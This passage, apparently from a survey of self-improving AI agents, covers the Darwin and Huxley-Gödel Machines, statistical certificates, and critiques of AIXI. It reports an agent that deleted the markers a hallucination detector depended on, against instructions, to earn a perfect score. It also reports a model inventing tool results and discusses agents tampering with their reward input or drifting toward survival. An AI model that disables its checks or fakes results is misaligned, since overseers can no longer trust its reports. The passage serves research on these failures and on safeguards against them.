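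The scores on the subsets also overstate the gains. On Polyglot, the best agent gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, but only 16.5 on the whole benchmark, rising from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

Many of the improvements were better tools. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace one passage without overwriting the rest, and to make several attempts and have a language model pick the best. The agent developed on SWE-bench also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the score by only about one point with either of two Claude models.

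### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score as a sign that an agent will also produce good descendants. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026; first version October 2025). The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

They define the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as

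$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal T,a)=E\Bigl[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal T_B,\,a)}U(a')\Bigr]$$

Here 𝒯 is the current family tree of agents, $\mathcal T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(\mathcal T_B,a)$ contains a and all its descendants in that tree. U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and π is the search procedure. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent among a and its descendants when the budget runs out.

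Nobody can calculate this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all test results in the branch so far. Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests, and its two children have passed 5 and 7 of 20. The pooled rate is 24 out of 60, or 40 percent. Agent B has passed 9 of 20, but its two children have passed 13 and 14 of 20, so its pooled rate is 60 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A over B, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to modify B.

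To choose which agent to modify, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its pooled rate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider if there have been few tests. The system chooses which agent to test next with a similar draw based on each agent's own results. Good agents therefore get more tests and have more weight in the pooled rate, which moves this average closer to the maximum in the definition. The system creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power of 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents.

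Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another self-modifying coding agent from 2025. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA always lets the agent with the best benchmark results write the next change. All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3 percent of the Polyglot tasks. Each system was limited to 800 tests.

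| System | SWE-bench | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. The time saving is large, but some of it comes from running modifications and tests in parallel rather than from judging agents by their descendants.

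Wang and colleagues also tested the estimate itself more directly. They compared each system's measure of an agent with the best score later achieved by any of the agent's descendants, leaving out results that would have made the comparison circular. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for the pooled rate, 0.44 for SICA's measure and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. These figures give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counts equally, the pooled rate's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, against 0.44 for SICA's measure, but its lead on Polyglot remains large.

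In a longer run with 8,000 tests, the system raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on the full SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked are solvable. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 tasks it had never seen. It solved 40.1 percent, a substantial improvement on the initial agent's 34.8 percent, but only one task more than SWE-agent, a leading design by human engineers, which solved 39.6 percent. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level.

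### The theorem that links it to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could do what a Gödel machine would do, given four assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent counts, so there is no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, and their expected results do not depend on when they take place or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
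- Every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

In the target theorem, the machine must decide whether continuing from the child or the parent will lead to a better agent. Under these assumptions, it can decide by comparing their CMPs.

The assumptions remove much of what distinguished the original machine. Schmidhuber designed it for a single life in which thinking uses up time that could have earned reward, while the theorem assumes that thinking uses no time and that the tests can be restarted as often as necessary. The theorem also requires the true CMP, but the working system has only an estimate, and the theorem gives no bound on how far a decision based on that estimate can be from the Gödel machine's.

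### Successors in 2026

Researchers wrote the procedure that prompts agents to improve in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the agents cannot change it. This works for programming because an agent that becomes a better programmer can also write better changes to its own code, whereas getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not help it do so.

*Hyperagents* (2026) therefore combines the part that performs the task and the part that generates changes into one program, lets the second part rewrite both, and keeps the archive of agents. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as high as the original system's. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an established fixed method. Guessing would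 score well above zero, so the first agent probably failed to give usable answers, and part of the gain must come from correcting this. The system also learned to write better reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives the agent more evidence when it writes a change. Previous systems usually showed the agent a single failed attempt. The new system can also show it one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

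A simplified model explains why this should help. Suppose each task requires ten features of the agent's code to be correct. After one failure, any of the ten could be the cause. If the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of these features, and both failures have the same cause, it must be one of those two. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely if the evidence is sound, but a real pair of failures may not provide sound evidence.

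Their system raised the Polyglot score of an agent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relatively small language model, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the agent's code. The same code reached 96.9 percent with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Earlier systems gained far less on this benchmark, but they used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new method.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes two other successors. Group-Evolving Agents combines ideas from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent and uses the reviewer's assessment as an additional signal before the full test.

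In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) concludes from a survey that systems can keep useful changes and, in some settings, get better at producing new ones. Existing studies do not establish that self-improvement accelerates reliably or can continue without limit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) adds that higher benchmark scores alone do not show that a system is safe or better at other kinds of task.

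### Higher scores without the intended improvement

Zhang and colleagues report a clear case of an agent that raised its score without doing the task. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to solve this problem.

To detect false reports, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools whenever it called the model.

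One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as filtering invented results out of the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find and the model could go on inventing results. This agent had not seen the scoring functions, but Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when agents could see them.

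Gödel Agent provides a milder example. The mathematics score of an unrestricted version rose to 90.6 percent, mainly because the agent had started asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. This solved the problems and nothing prohibited it, but the higher score is little evidence that the agent had found a better method. The score also did not include the cost of the stronger models.

A Gödel machine could also fail in both ways, by tampering with its reward sensor, or by paying for outside help if its utility function ignored costs. But a utility function can depend on what actually happened, such as how many commands the computer ran. The researchers' test relied only on a record that the agent's own code produced. Moving the measurement out of the agent's reach would have prevented this particular trick. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, an unmodifiable part of the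 system that can evaluate and stop the rest.

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the tasks the agent had failed. An agent could have exploited this by storing the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this, and the gains on other benchmarks make stored answers unlikely to be the main explanation for the improvement.

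### What is left of the Gödel machine

Like the 2003 Gödel machine, the new systems work on their own code, but they also have a practical way to find promising changes, which the earlier design lacked. Schmidhuber relied on a search through all programs that write proofs, whereas a language model can suggest a useful tool within minutes.

The table compares them with the original machine and with the success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undoes changes that did not increase the rate of reward.

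| System | What can change | When a change survives | Chances to try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All the software | A proof shows that switching has higher utility | None |
| Success-story algorithm | The learner's instruction probabilities | The reward rate has risen since the change | None |
| Gödel Agent | The agent's code, including its improvement routine | The language model decides to keep it | Repeated tests |
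| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The agent's code | The child works, and good results bring it more descendants | Repeated tests and an archive |

*Goedel Machines* criticizes traditional learning algorithms for being hardwired. By that standard, the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines are only partly self-referential, because people wrote the search procedure and no agent can alter it. Gödel Agent comes closer, since it can rewrite its improvement routine, but it has no equivalent of the original machine's proof. The original theorem guarantees only that a proven change is better than continuing the present search, and Gödel Agent lacks this guarantee. Yin and colleagues, who introduced Gödel Agent, overstate the theorem when they describe the original machine as proven to find globally optimal solutions.

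These systems judge changes by measured results, which makes them closer to the success-story algorithm than to the Gödel Machine in this respect. The Huxley-Gödel Machine resembles the success-story algorithm most. It values an agent by all the later results in its branch, just as the success-story algorithm values a change by all the reward that followed, including the effects of later changes.

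The success-story algorithm could try each change only once, whereas the new systems can compare parent and child on the same tasks. The archive also keeps poor changes, because their descendants may later do well. This is closer to biological evolution than to either of Schmidhuber's methods. The names include "Gödel" because the idea of self-modification came from the Gödel machine, but these systems do not guarantee that a change is an improvement.

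Tests also avoid the Löbian obstacle, because a system can run its successor without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound. But a good test result does not show that later self-modifications will be good, which the Gödel Machine's proof was meant to show.

### Statistical guarantees

An agent's test score depends partly on luck, so choosing the agent with the highest score favors lucky ones. Suppose 80 agents each had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The best score would typically be about 65 percent, even though all the agents are equally good. Real agents' scores vary less than this because the agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks, but the highest score still tends to overstate an agent's ability.

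*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a self-modification is justified only if it raises the agent's score on test data and the range of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. Without this limit, the agent could keep modifying itself until a version happened to fit the tests.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. The agent can use any method to propose a change, but it may adopt the change only after a separate test confirms the improvement. Each test gets part of a fixed error budget. If the total is 5 percent, the first test could have a 2.5 percent chance of approving a change that is not an improvement, the second 1.25 percent, the third 0.625 percent and so on. The chance of ever adopting such a change then stays below 5 percent, however many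 changes the agent considers.

This is the closest of the new methods to Schmidhuber's idea of acting only on a guarantee, but it needs a lot of data. If a new agent solves 3 percentage points more tasks than the old one, certifying the improvement with Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes very little about the data, takes about 8,200 tasks in the first test and 22,000 in the tenth. A sharper test might need only a tenth as many if the two agents agree on most tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has just 500. Reusing the same tasks would undermine the guarantee, because the agent may have adapted to them.

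The certificate also establishes less than the target theorem does. It shows that the new version scores higher on a specified measure, but it doesn't compare the change with what further searching might find. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test prevents more mistakes but takes more resources and misses more real improvements.

### Whether proof is becoming practical

Proofs that a computer can check have become much easier to produce. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, a major result in group theory, after six years of work. In 2025 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math Inc., worked with guidance from mathematicians and took about three weeks to complete a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. The search Schmidhuber proposed, through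 all short proof-writing programs, could not in practice have produced such proofs.

However, both projects began with a precise theorem and a human proof. For a self-modifying agent, even stating the theorem is difficult. One of the most productive changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a tool that replaces a passage of text only if it occurs exactly once in the file. It should be possible to prove that the tool does this. To prove that the tool makes the agent solve more tasks, one would also have to formalize:

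- the Python code and the computer that runs it, including time limits and possible errors;
- the language model, whose response to the new tool depends on billions of numbers that nobody can summarize in a few axioms;
- the tasks the agent will face, with their probabilities;
- the utility function, including the price of computation;
- what the agent would do without the change, including any better changes it might find later.

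*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a self-improving program based on a language model could satisfy Schmidhuber's definition of a Gödel machine and inherit his optimality theorem. The designer must still supply the axioms and the utility function, the most difficult items on the list, as data that the program can read but not change.

Test results could replace some of this knowledge. If the axioms state that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, a statistical certificate becomes a theorem about expected scores, the kind of theorem that Schmidhuber's uncertainty axioms allow. The guarantee then depends on whether that axiom is true.

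Proof is more promising for properties that do not depend on how the language model behaves. For example, the system could reject any change that lacks a machine-checked proof that the new code still adds a marker to the record every time it runs a tool. That property concerns ordinary code, and requiring the proof would have blocked the agent that disabled the detector. The proof would not show that a change was an improvement, so the system would still need tests for that.

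## How the three proposals compare with AIXI as models of general intelligence

Only the Gödel machine is designed for the whole of AIXI's task, although Schmidhuber also proposed agents that use the Speed Prior and OOPS as components. The table compares the three proposals with AIXI and its computable version, AIXItl.

| System | Task | Assumption about the world | What "optimal" means | Cost | Can it change itself? |
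|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Maximize lifetime reward | Some program generates the environment's responses, possibly with random input | Highest expected reward under a universal mixture of environments | Not computable | No |
| AIXItl | Maximize lifetime reward | Same as AIXI | A provable rating at least as high as that of any agent within its limits | About $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, after a much longer set-up | No |
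| Speed Prior | Predict data | Data that take long to compute are improbable | Expected loss close to the minimum, if the assumption holds | Computable, but known methods take exponential time in general | No |
| OOPS | Solve a series of tasks | Solutions are quick to test, and every test can start afresh | At most about 8 times slower than a bias-optimal search | Up to $8k/P(p)$ steps if program p solves the task in k steps | Partly: programs can change the search probabilities |
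| Gödel machine | Maximize any formal utility function | Whatever its axioms state | Each change is better than continuing the present search | Unknown time until the first proof, which uses up its own lifetime | Yes, all of its software |

AIXI and the Gödel machine also have different roles in the theory. Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, and AIXI describes that endpoint. They list recursive improvement, which the Gödel machine models formally, as one of four possible paths from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger systems, new paradigms and collectives of many agents.

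### What each system does with two boxes

In Schmidhuber's two-box example, the left box holds 100n francs in trial n and the right box holds $2^n$, so the right box becomes better in trial 10, with 1,024 francs against 1,000. If the game lasts 20 trials, an agent that always opens the left box earns 21,000 francs, while one that switches to the right box in trial 10 earns about 2.1 million.

OOPS can compare programs only by their results so far. After nine trials, "always open the left box" and "open the left box nine times, then the right" have both earned 4,500 francs, so past trials cannot separate them. The first program is shorter, so OOPS will normally find it before the second. It could test the second program only by playing trial 10, which the agent cannot undo.

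The Speed Prior can be used to predict observations but not to choose actions. After observations of 2, 4 and 8 francs, it would assign a high probability to 16, since a short and fast program can double a number, but it does not determine which box to choose.

AIXI combines prediction with planning, so it can weigh the cost of exploring. The agent sees only the contents of the box it opens. Opening the right box in the first three trials, which might be enough to suggest the doubling rule, costs 586 francs in lost reward. Knowing the rule is worth 24 francs if the game ends after trial 10, 972 francs if it ends after trial 11, and over two million if it ends after trial 20. AIXI opens the right box early if its prior gives enough weight to rules under which that box eventually pays. AIXItl does so only if a program within its limits can prove a high enough rating for that course of action.

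A Gödel machine whose initial solver always opens the left box will keep doing so until it proves that a change would increase its expected utility. It can record the amounts it has seen as theorems, but it also needs an axiom implying that the doubling is likely to continue. If the axioms state the rule for both boxes, the proof needs only a short calculation. If they state only that some program computes the contents, the machine must prove an upper bound on the combined probability of all the rules under which the right box yields too little to justify switching. It may not do this before trial 10.

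### AIS and a learner built from OOPS

Schmidhuber's AIS is AIXI with the Speed Prior S in place of M. It plans in the same way but gives little weight to environments that take long to compute. Its predictions of the next input converge to the true probabilities if S dominates the true environment. This condition excludes many environments, such as one that produces a fair coin toss in every cycle, because S does not dominate the distribution of a fair coin. AIXI's convergence guarantee covers the coin-toss environment.

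In return, a computer can calculate the predictions of AIS to any desired accuracy, but planning still takes a great deal of computation. With two possible actions and four possible inputs per cycle, planning 20 cycles ahead involves $8^{20}$ sequences, or about $10^{18}$, and AIS requires a value of S for each. S also penalizes only the running time of the environment's program. In AIS, as in AIXI, the environment waits while the agent calculates.

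*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a universal agent, AIQI, that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling the environment. It predicts the reward over the next H steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of M levels. With ten levels, a reward of 0.37 becomes 0.3, and adding levels can make the rounding error as small as desired. Predicting this single number avoids listing every sequence of future inputs, but universal induction over such numbers is still uncomputable.

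Schmidhuber's more practical proposal uses two copies of OOPS. One looks for a model of the world, and the other uses that model to choose actions. Each cycle has three steps:

1. For a fixed time, the first copy searches for a program that predicts past inputs and rewards better than the best one so far.
2. For another fixed time, the second copy searches for a control program that earns more reward than the best one so far when it acts inside the predicted world.
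3. The agent carries out the first action of the best control program, and the next cycle begins.

This design turns planning into a problem that OOPS can handle. The agent can quickly test a policy on a program that predicts trial 10, even though it cannot test the policy on trial 10 in the real world. If the first copy has found the rules "100n" and "$2^n$", the second only has to find a program that changes boxes at the right time. Schmidhuber based the design on a system from around 1990, in which one neural network modelled the world and another learned to act in it.

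The agent's main weakness is that it relies on a single model, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. If the agent has never opened the right box, many models fit its records equally well, and the three steps give it no reason to find out which is correct. A control program can also exploit errors in the model, because it is scored in the predicted world. Schmidhuber leaves open how far ahead the agent should predict, and accepts that the method may not be the best way to spend limited time. For instance, it fixes the division of time between the two searches in advance. A Gödel machine could start with this learner as its solver and change the division once it had proved that doing so would be beneficial.

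### Schmidhuber's case against AIXItl and Hutter search

Schmidhuber considers AIXItl and Hutter search the closest relatives of the Gödel machine. He objects mainly that neither can modify its own proof searcher. Both always go through all proofs in order of length, however slow this is. He estimates that the resulting constants are typically far greater than $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher, and its utility function can count every step the search takes.

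He also argues that Hutter search proves more than necessary. To factor one number, a user has to wait for a proof that some program factors every number correctly within a known time. A Gödel machine would only have to prove that running a certain program on that number is worth the time. This criticism is fair when a problem comes up once, but if the user has many numbers to factor, the general proof may save more time than it takes to find.

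AIXItl also has a narrower goal than a Gödel machine, which accepts any goal that its designer can formalize. AIXItl maximizes expected reward under a distribution that a program can approximate from below.

All these advantages depend on proofs that the machine may never find. Until it finds the first, it consists of its initial solver and an initial searcher with a large constant of its own. AIXItl's guarantee is less conditional because, once set-up is complete, its rating matches that of every agent within its limits. Schmidhuber suggested that a Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its initial solver, which would in theory combine the two guarantees. But the machine would have to run through AIXItl's enormous set-up phase or find a better solver before it ended.

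The Gödel machine's guarantee may therefore never take effect, while the other takes effect too late to be useful. The Gödel machine has the advantage when useful changes have short proofs, as in the lever example, but for most real problems nobody knows whether such proofs exist.

### How optimal AIXI is

In his papers from 2003 to 2006, Schmidhuber criticizes the amount of computation AIXI requires but accepts that it is optimal. Later work by Hutter himself and Jan Leike, then his doctoral student, undermined the claim that AIXI is optimal.

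Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", in the words that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes. Their measure gives each policy π, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of π in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the weight of that environment in the universal mixture. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximizes this sum. This holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal machine.

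The choice of machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other leads to none. A universal mixture can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the rewarded action and below 0.001 if it doesn't.

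Leike and Hutter go on to construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow any computable policy π, however poor:

1. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After any other action, ν gives no reward ever again.
2. Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number. It is still universal, because it contains ξ.
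3. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions. No observation can therefore change their relative weights, which remain 1 to ε.
4. Any other action earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. If π is worth more than ε, AIXI follows π.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI would follow a policy worth 2 percent of the maximum and never try another. The machine behind this prior need not look very strange, since programs written for the original machine need only seven extra bits to run on it. A rule that excluded machines with long translations would need a reference machine, and choosing that machine would raise the same problem.

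Prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine alters the number of errors M makes by at most a constant, because a predictor sees the correct bit after every guess, whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right.

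Two other results that Schmidhuber cites in AIXI's favour give it little support. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every policy, because for any two policies, some environment rewards only one of them once their actions differ. The second is that AIXI's average reward approaches the best possible, which holds only if some policy can achieve this in every environment in the class being considered. The class of all computable environments fails this condition because some of them contain traps from which no agent can recover.

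AIXI learns to predict the reward of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, which makes the average shortfall from the best achievable reward tend to zero for any choice of machine. But the shortfall is measured only against what is still achievable, so an agent that has fallen into a trap meets the standard easily. BayesExp also has to try actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to sharply reduce its reward.

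### The Gödel machine's dependence on its axioms and initial code

A Gödel machine has the same weakness if its designer writes the dogmatic prior into its environment axioms. Suppose its solver follows π, and π is worth more than ε. Under the axioms, any new program that departs from π is worth less than ε, so switching to it is worse than continuing. If the machine's proofs are sound, it will never prove a target theorem in favour of such a program. The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it defines optimality by expected utility under whatever distribution the axioms specify.

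A designer would probably not choose this prior deliberately. But using a broad prior such as Solomonoff's requires choosing a universal machine, so the designer then faces the same problem as with AIXI.

A Gödel machine's behaviour depends on its initial code in a way that AIXI's does not. AIXI with a reasonable prior changes its behaviour as soon as another action has a higher expected reward. A Gödel machine with the same prior must also find a proof, in time, that the change is worth making. Until then it keeps its initial solver, so a machine that starts by always opening the left box may keep doing so even with a sensible prior. The proofs it finds depend in turn on the initial probabilities of its proof techniques.

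Some priors can also cause problems for agents that depend on proofs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any actions. This result does not carry over directly to a Gödel machine, which acts through its solver while it searches for proofs, but a similar prior might still leave it unable to justify any improvement.

This criticism weakens Schmidhuber's claims less than it weakens the original claims for AIXI, because he calls each change optimal only relative to the machine's starting point. But for the same reason, the theorem is no reason to consider the machine intelligent in any absolute sense.

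### Measuring intelligence when time is limited

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how long an agent takes to decide. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built to maximize this measure would calculate forever and never act.

One of two ways to include time in the measure is to change the weights of the environments, for example by replacing program length with Levin's Kt complexity, so that environments that take long to compute count for less. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe did this with a variant of Kt in an intelligence test they proposed in 2010. As with AIS, changing only the weights still allows the agent unlimited time to think.

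Orseau and Ring limit the agent itself, giving it a fixed number of steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory for its code and data. They combine Legg's measure with bounded optimality, an idea from the 1990s by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asked which program performs best on a given computer. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the program it will run in the next cycle, so it can rewrite itself completely. Its score is its expected utility over all environments, including the effects of every later rewrite.

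They describe this kind of self-modification as the core idea of the Gödel machine. The best agent under their definition is a program that a computer can run, but no algorithm can identify it. A Gödel machine might move towards such a program one proven improvement at a time, with no guarantee of getting close. AIXItl approaches the same target by trying every program up to a certain length.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also quotes a psychologically oriented definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, which goes further by making working with insufficient knowledge and resources part of intelligence. By that standard, AIXI would not be an ideal of intelligence, because it never lacks resources. The Gödel machine at least has to use its time sparingly, because reasoning takes up part of its single lifetime.

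### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI's formula places the agent outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to alter their mind. A real agent runs on a physical computer that its own actions can damage, but AIXI would plan as though it could still choose the best actions after such damage.

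The Gödel machine's axioms describe its hardware and initial software, so it can reason about what a change to its code would do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. The Gödel machine's target theorem incorporates both conditions.

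The Alignment Forum's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a thought experiment that Orseau and Ring discussed in 2011. An agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except repeat a default action. Accepting is right if the offer is real but disastrous if it is not. A Gödel machine would accept only if it could prove that the expected reward outweighed everything it would give up. If one of its axioms falsely stated that the offer was real, requiring a proof would not protect it.

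Changes made from outside are harder to handle. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot predict, even in principle, that people will update their code or give them new sensors. Orseau and Ring allow one exception, in which outsiders propose new code to a Gödel machine along with a proof that it is better. The claim seems too strong for the Gödel machine, because Schmidhuber's formal definition lets the environment influence the machine's next state, and his version for unreliable hardware gives every state a probability. A designer could therefore write axioms about outside interference. But these axioms would have to cover changes to the proof checker itself, and Schmidhuber does not show how the machine could rely on its proofs after such a change.

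In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world, which the agent can program to show it anything, including the maximum reward. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world with no box. A reward-maximizing agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

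$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

A delusion box lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward signal. If a reward-maximizing agent such as AIXI expects an average reward of 0.5, it uses the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not avoid the box either.

If the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, a reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box may come to behave like one that aims only to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its program. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has programmed itself. A designer could give a Gödel machine the goal of seeking knowledge, but that would not make it useful for other purposes.

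Orseau and Ring's paper of 2012 removes the boundary between agent and world completely. The environment stores the agent's program and also runs it, so the physics of the world determines how much the agent can compute. Write $\pi_t$ for the content of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

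where ρ is the probability distribution that describes the world, u is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time t. The formula contains no maximum over later actions, since everything that happens after the start follows from the world's own laws. The only choice is the initial program, $\pi_1$, which may have up to a fixed number of bits.

In their example, set in the Game of Life, an agent starts as a square of cells. It has utility as long as a pattern called its heart survives, and it must avoid travelling patterns that could destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

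This definition states the problem of which solver, axioms and searcher a designer should put in a Gödel machine's first program before switching it on, but it does not help to solve that problem. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the definition is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Fallenstein and Soares started from this framework and showed that an agent that reasons about its own future versions can run into the Löbian obstacle.

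### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Recent work tries to treat AIXI as part of its environment while keeping its universal prior. The simplest method is to have M predict the agent's actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this variant, which they call joint AIXI, and find that it can fail in a trivial environment where the reward always equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the reward will equal the action, although it has seen the rule hold every time.

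The proof assumes that an opponent chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling M's predictions so that they add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, even when an opponent chooses the actions.

AIXI also has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a remedy in reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may use the same device. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. An AIXI with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses.

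In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use reflective oracles to define an agent that is uncertain about itself. Each of its hypotheses is a whole universe that includes the agent, and it learns about its own behaviour by observing it. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge even when the other agents in that universe keep learning and changing. This extends results that Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt set out in their 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

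An agent's uncertainty about itself can change what it does. Suppose two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the opponent does, so two such agents earn 1 each. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, so they can cooperate and earn 3 each. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is rational, and standard game theory recommends defection.

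The Gödel machine starts with an exact description of its own code and has to prove what follows from it, whereas these embedded agents start with a broad prior and learn about themselves from evidence, as they do about everything else. They don't need proofs, but their calculations are far beyond what any computer can do.

Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an underrated approach, partly because a program can approximate its behaviour in the limit. They say its main defect is that it assumes unlimited computation, and that it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to decide whether an improvement is worth the time it takes to find and install. This theory cannot yet model that decision, because an agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from a faster subroutine.
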